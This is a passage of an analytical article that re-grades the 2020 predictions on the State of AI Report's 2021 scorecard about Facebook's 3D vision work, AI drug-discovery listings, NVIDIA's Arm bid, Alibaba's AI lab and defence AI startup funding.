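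None of this had an obvious effect on what people could do with a headset by October 2021. Facebook released the Quest 2 in October 2020, but its earlier headsets could already use cameras to track the wearer's movements and hands. The smart glasses it launched with Ray-Ban in September 2021 had no display. Facebook's most prominent vision result in the 2021 deck was SEER, a convolutional network for 2D images that learned from a billion Instagram pictures.

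The scorecard's justification, "Nothing major in 3D computer vision", is too broad. In the same deck, Hogarth and Benaich described "remarkable progress" in generating new views of a scene from existing images, which is a 3D vision problem. They also reported that a team from Oxford, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Intel had beaten the record for labelling the parts of 3D scenes by 3.3 percentage points. Hogarth and Benaich presumably meant that nothing major had come from Facebook.

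That narrower claim can be checked only in part. Anyone can list Facebook's papers and compare their scores, but deciding which ones are major breakthroughs takes judgement. A researcher impressed by the real-time rendering work could argue for a grade of "Sort of". "No" is still more convincing, because none of these results stood out from its field as AlphaFold 2 did. Hogarth and Benaich also had no reason to be harsh, since a more generous grade would have raised their own score.

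## Predictions judged on company deals, closures and funding

The other four predictions were about business events: a listing or sale in drug discovery, NVIDIA's purchase of Arm, the closure of a corporate AI lab and fundraising by defence startups. Only the drug discovery grade is beyond serious dispute, although such events usually leave a public record and so should be easier to grade than a "major breakthrough".

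### Recursion and Exscientia

Recursion, based in Utah, tests large numbers of compounds on cells and uses computer vision to search microscope images for effects that might lead to a drug. It listed on Nasdaq on 16 April 2021 and raised $436 million. Exscientia, based in Oxford, used AI to design drug molecules. Hogarth and Benaich credited it with finding drug candidates after making only a tenth of the usual number of compounds. It listed on 1 October 2021, the last day of the prediction window, at a valuation they put at over $3 billion. The State of AI Report website lists Recursion's valuation as about $2.9 billion and Exscientia's as similar.

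The prediction's $1 billion threshold may apply only to an acquisition or also to a listing. The Yes grade is correct either way, because both companies were worth far more than $1 billion when they listed. It would be wrong only if the threshold meant the money raised in the IPO, which is unlikely because the price of an acquisition reflects the value of the whole company.

The prediction wasn't very bold. Schrödinger and Relay Therapeutics, which both rely heavily on computation to find drugs, had already listed on Nasdaq in 2020, and investors were keen on biotechnology. Still, Hogarth and Benaich named two private companies as examples, and both went public within the year.

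A listing reflects investors' demand for the shares and doesn't show that the drugs work. In 2018 the State of AI Report had predicted positive trial results for the first treatment discovered with machine learning, and it graded that prediction a miss. By October 2021 Exscientia had brought three AI-designed drugs into Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. Its Japanese partner Sumitomo dropped the first, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, by 2022 because the early results did not meet its criteria. Exscientia stopped work on another, for cancer, in 2023.

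Recursion agreed to buy Exscientia in August 2024 and completed the deal that November. It paid in shares worth about $688 million when the companies announced the merger, less than a quarter of Exscientia's value at its listing. That price was below the prediction's $1 billion threshold.

In May 2025 the combined company stopped developing three drugs. One was REC-994, Recursion's most advanced drug. Longer follow-up had not confirmed its early signs of benefit. REC-4881, a treatment for an inherited condition that causes bowel polyps, had more encouraging results. It reduced patients' polyp burden by a median of 43% after 13 weeks, though the trial was small and had no placebo group. Recursion began 2026 with a new chief executive, Najat Khan, and no approved drug. Its shares traded at less than a third of their 2021 listing price.

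### NVIDIA's bid for Arm

NVIDIA and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that owned Arm, announced the takeover on 13 September 2020, eighteen days before the prediction. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, many of which compete with NVIDIA. Arm (2020) gave the price as $40 billion. NVIDIA would pay $21.5 billion in shares, $12 billion in cash and up to $5 billion more if Arm met financial targets, and would give Arm's employees $1.5 billion in shares. The companies needed approval from regulators in Britain, China, the European Union and the United States. They expected to complete the deal in about 18 months, around March 2022.

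Hogarth and Benaich had already given reasons for their doubt in the 2020 deck. They listed six cross-border takeover bids, mostly for chip companies, on which governments had acted since 2016. Governments had blocked five of them, at least in effect, while China had allowed the sixth, NVIDIA's own purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Hogarth and Benaich chose these examples to show how political such deals had become, so five out of six isn't a reliable estimate of the odds that a government would block a bid.

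The deck also covered Hermann Hauser's objections to the sale. Besides the threat to Arm's neutrality, he feared that American ownership would give the US government control over Arm's exports. Fortune (2020) quoted his warning that the White House, not Downing Street, would decide whether British companies could export products containing Arm designs. Arm's chief executive, Simon Segars, replied that US export rules depended on where a technology was designed and licensed, not on who owned it.

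Graphcore, the NVIDIA competitor in which Benaich had declared a stake, also opposed the deal. Its chief executive, Nigel Toon, said publicly in 2020 that the takeover could limit other companies' access to leading processor designs. In February 2021 Hauser told CNBC that Graphcore had also sent a "major submission" to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. Graphcore declined to comment on the filing, according to Data Center Dynamics. Competition Policy International's *Graphcore Asks UK Watchdog To Block Nvidia’s Arm Acquisition* notes that Hauser had himself invested in Graphcore through his venture capital firm. Hogarth and Benaich did not mention that investment when they presented his objections.

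Regulators took most of their decisive steps after the prediction window closed. The CMA's *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry* (2021) gives the dates for Britain.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 September 2020 | NVIDIA and SoftBank announce the deal |
| 6 January 2021 | The CMA invites comments |
| 19 April 2021 | The British government intervenes on national security grounds |
| about May 2021 | NVIDIA applies for approval in China |
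| 20 August 2021 | Britain publishes a summary of the CMA's findings, which raise competition concerns |
| September 2021 | NVIDIA applies for approval in the EU |
| **1 October 2021** | **The prediction window closes** |
| **12 October 2021** | **The scorecard grades the prediction Yes** |
| 27 October 2021 | The European Commission opens an in-depth investigation |
| 16 November 2021 | The British government orders an in-depth investigation |
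| 2 December 2021 | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sues to block the deal |
| 8 February 2022 | NVIDIA and SoftBank abandon the deal |

The timing makes the grade hard to defend. If the prediction meant that NVIDIA would not complete the purchase within twelve months, it was almost certain to come true, because the companies expected to need eighteen. NVIDIA's Mellanox deal, about a sixth of the size, had taken more than thirteen months. Early readers assumed the prediction meant that the purchase would never go through, which nobody could grade in October 2021. On the day the 2020 report came out, the technology site Sifted reported that Hogarth and Benaich expected the deal to fail for political reasons.

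The evidence on the scorecard, that the acquisition "has not completed by its deadline", was also inaccurate, because the eighteen months still had five months to run. On slide 112 of the same deck, Hogarth and Benaich wrote that NVIDIA had said it would miss the deadline and need an extension into September 2022. Telecompaper's *EU opens in-depth investigation into Nvidia takeover of Arm on competition concerns* (2021) agrees that NVIDIA had warned in August of delays, but says the company had given no new deadline. Slide 112 has a lone question mark below the text, which fits an undecided outcome better than an unqualified Yes.

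"Sort of" would have been a fairer grade at the time, close to the "half-right" that Fortune's Jeremy Kahn gave it. It would also match how the State of AI Report graded a later prediction. In 2025 the report predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some 2026 US elections. It graded that prediction as partial because the opposition had become a campaign issue but the elections had not yet taken place.

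Events soon supported the original forecast. The European Commission was concerned that NVIDIA would be able to restrict its rivals' access to Arm's technology (*Commission opens in-depth investigation into proposed acquisition of Arm by NVIDIA*, 2021). The deadline for its decision was 15 March 2022, just after the original eighteen months ran out (Smith, *European Union Regulators Open Probe Into NVIDIA-Arm Acquisition*, 2021). The FTC (2021) alleged harm to competition in three worldwide markets, including driver-assistance systems and networking equipment for data centres. These objections were versions of Hauser's argument about neutrality.

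SoftBank (2022) blamed "significant regulatory challenges" for the end of the deal. It kept the $1.25 billion NVIDIA had paid in advance, and NVIDIA kept a 20-year licence to Arm's technology. Arm listed on Nasdaq in September 2023 at a value of about $54 billion, well above NVIDIA's offer. The forecast was graded Yes too early, but it proved right for much the same reasons Hogarth and Benaich had given.

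### Alibaba's AI lab

The lab on the scorecard was Alibaba AI Labs, best known for the Tmall Genie smart speaker. In January 2021 an Alibaba employee wrote on Maimai, a Chinese career networking site, that the lab had "fizzled out" and that Alibaba had deleted the lab's web pages. The post became the most popular on the site. Jeff Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford, summarised a Chinese article about it in the ChinAI newsletter *Alibaba's AI Lab Fizzles Out*. Hogarth and Benaich probably relied on it, since the scorecard's wording nearly repeats the headline and Ding had reviewed their 2020 report.

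The evidence for a closure was weak. Alibaba denied it and said it had merged the lab into its cloud computing division under a professor, Tan Ping. Ding doubted that explanation, comparing it to a sacked employee's claim to have resigned, but he also called the story "gossipy". He noted that DAMO Academy, Alibaba's main research arm, would continue its AI work. Alibaba presented a ten-trillion-parameter model in October 2021.

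The date of the closure is also a problem. According to ChinAI, Alibaba's chief executive may have shut the lab as early as 2019. If so, the lab closed before the prediction was made, and only the news came out during the period it covered.

Other evidence also pointed to a change in Alibaba's approach. Its founder, Jack Ma, had said in 2017 that more than 90% of the company's research had to reach the market. The lab sold millions of its speakers, but many of its other products failed. Moving the lab into a business division was consistent with Ma's demand, though it didn't mean Alibaba was giving up on AI. The company was still reorganising its AI teams five years later. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026) describes a new division, led by the chief executive, that covers everything from basic research to consumer apps.

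Uber would have been a much clearer example, but it closed its AI Labs in May 2020, more than four months before the prediction. Hogarth and Benaich may have got the idea from that closure. Element AI, a Canadian startup whose disappointing sale came in late 2020, doesn't qualify because it had no parent company to change strategy.

A slide about self-driving cars elsewhere in the 2021 deck provided better evidence. Hogarth and Benaich reported there that Uber and Lyft had both disposed of their autonomous-vehicle teams. In December 2020, Uber transferred its unit to the startup Aurora and invested $400 million, in return for a 26% stake. Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in July 2021. Both companies had decided to stop developing their own self-driving cars, and both sales fell within the prediction window.

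The units that Uber and Lyft sold were development divisions as well as research labs, and the buyers continued their work. The sales therefore don't meet the "shuts down" condition, and Alibaba's lab probably doesn't either. But the sales clearly marked a change of strategy, and their dates are not in doubt. "No" would have been as reasonable a grade as "Sort of" on the Alibaba evidence alone, but the Uber and Lyft sales make half credit easier to justify.

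### Defence startups in China and Europe

The 2020 report predicted that a wave of Chinese and European defence startups would together raise over $100 million in response to American military activity and investment in AI. When the report came out, Hogarth and Benaich pointed to growing investor interest in European military AI, according to Sifted. A year later, the scorecard said that funding "did not reach this level, yet", without giving a total or naming any companies.

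Hogarth and Benaich had been more thorough with a similar prediction from 2019, that new language-technology companies would raise $100 million. On the scorecard for the 2019 predictions, they named eleven companies and the amount each had raised. Part of the difference is that a few large rounds can prove a Yes, while a No requires checking every round that might count. But without a total or a list for the 2020 prediction, readers can't check how close it came.

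The known European rounds were small. Preligens, a French company that uses AI to analyse satellite images for armed forces, raised €20 million (about $24 million) in November 2020. The British AI company Faculty raised £30 million (about $42 million) in May 2021, but defence was only one part of its business. Even counting all of Faculty's round, the total is about $66 million. Smaller or unannounced rounds would increase that total, but probably not to the predicted amount.

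The Chinese total depends almost entirely on which companies count as "defence-focused". Many Chinese AI companies sell the same software to banks, police forces and the military, and military contracts are often secret. One example is 4Paradigm, which raised $700 million in January 2021, seven times the threshold. In 2023 the US government put it on a trade blacklist over its support for China's military modernisation, but it probably shouldn't count as defence-focused because most of its customers were commercial.

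American startups raised far more, with three rounds in 2021 totaling at least $810 million, over eight times what the prediction required from China and Europe combined. Anduril, which makes autonomous surveillance and weapons systems, raised $450 million at a valuation of $4.6 billion. Shield AI, whose software pilots unmanned aircraft, raised $210 million, and Rebellion Defense raised more than $150 million.

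The same figures cast doubt on the data in the 2021 deck. A chart there put total investment in defence AI between 2010 and 2021 at €0.6 billion, across 77 rounds, but the three American rounds alone were worth almost €0.7 billion. The chart must have left out some large deals, perhaps because the database listed those companies under another category. If Hogarth and Benaich used the same data to grade the prediction, they could have missed Chinese or European rounds as well.

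"No" is still the most likely grade on an ordinary reading, but the "yet" soon proved apt. On 9 November 2021 Helsing, a German company that develops AI for military equipment, announced €100 million (about $116 million) from the investment firm of Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek. That was enough to pass the threshold on its own, but it came 39 days after the window closed and four weeks after the scorecard. Even an earlier announcement might have earned only a "Sort of", because one large round would hardly have been a wave.

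The wave of funding came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which gave European governments and investors a much stronger reason to fund defence than the example of American startups had. Helsing raised €600 million in June 2025, at a valuation of about €12 billion. Quantum Systems, a German maker of AI-guided drones, raised €340 million in two rounds that year. In January 2026 the French startup Harmattan AI raised $200 million in a round led by the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. That was twice what Hogarth and Benaich had expected all defence AI startups in China and Europe to raise in a year.
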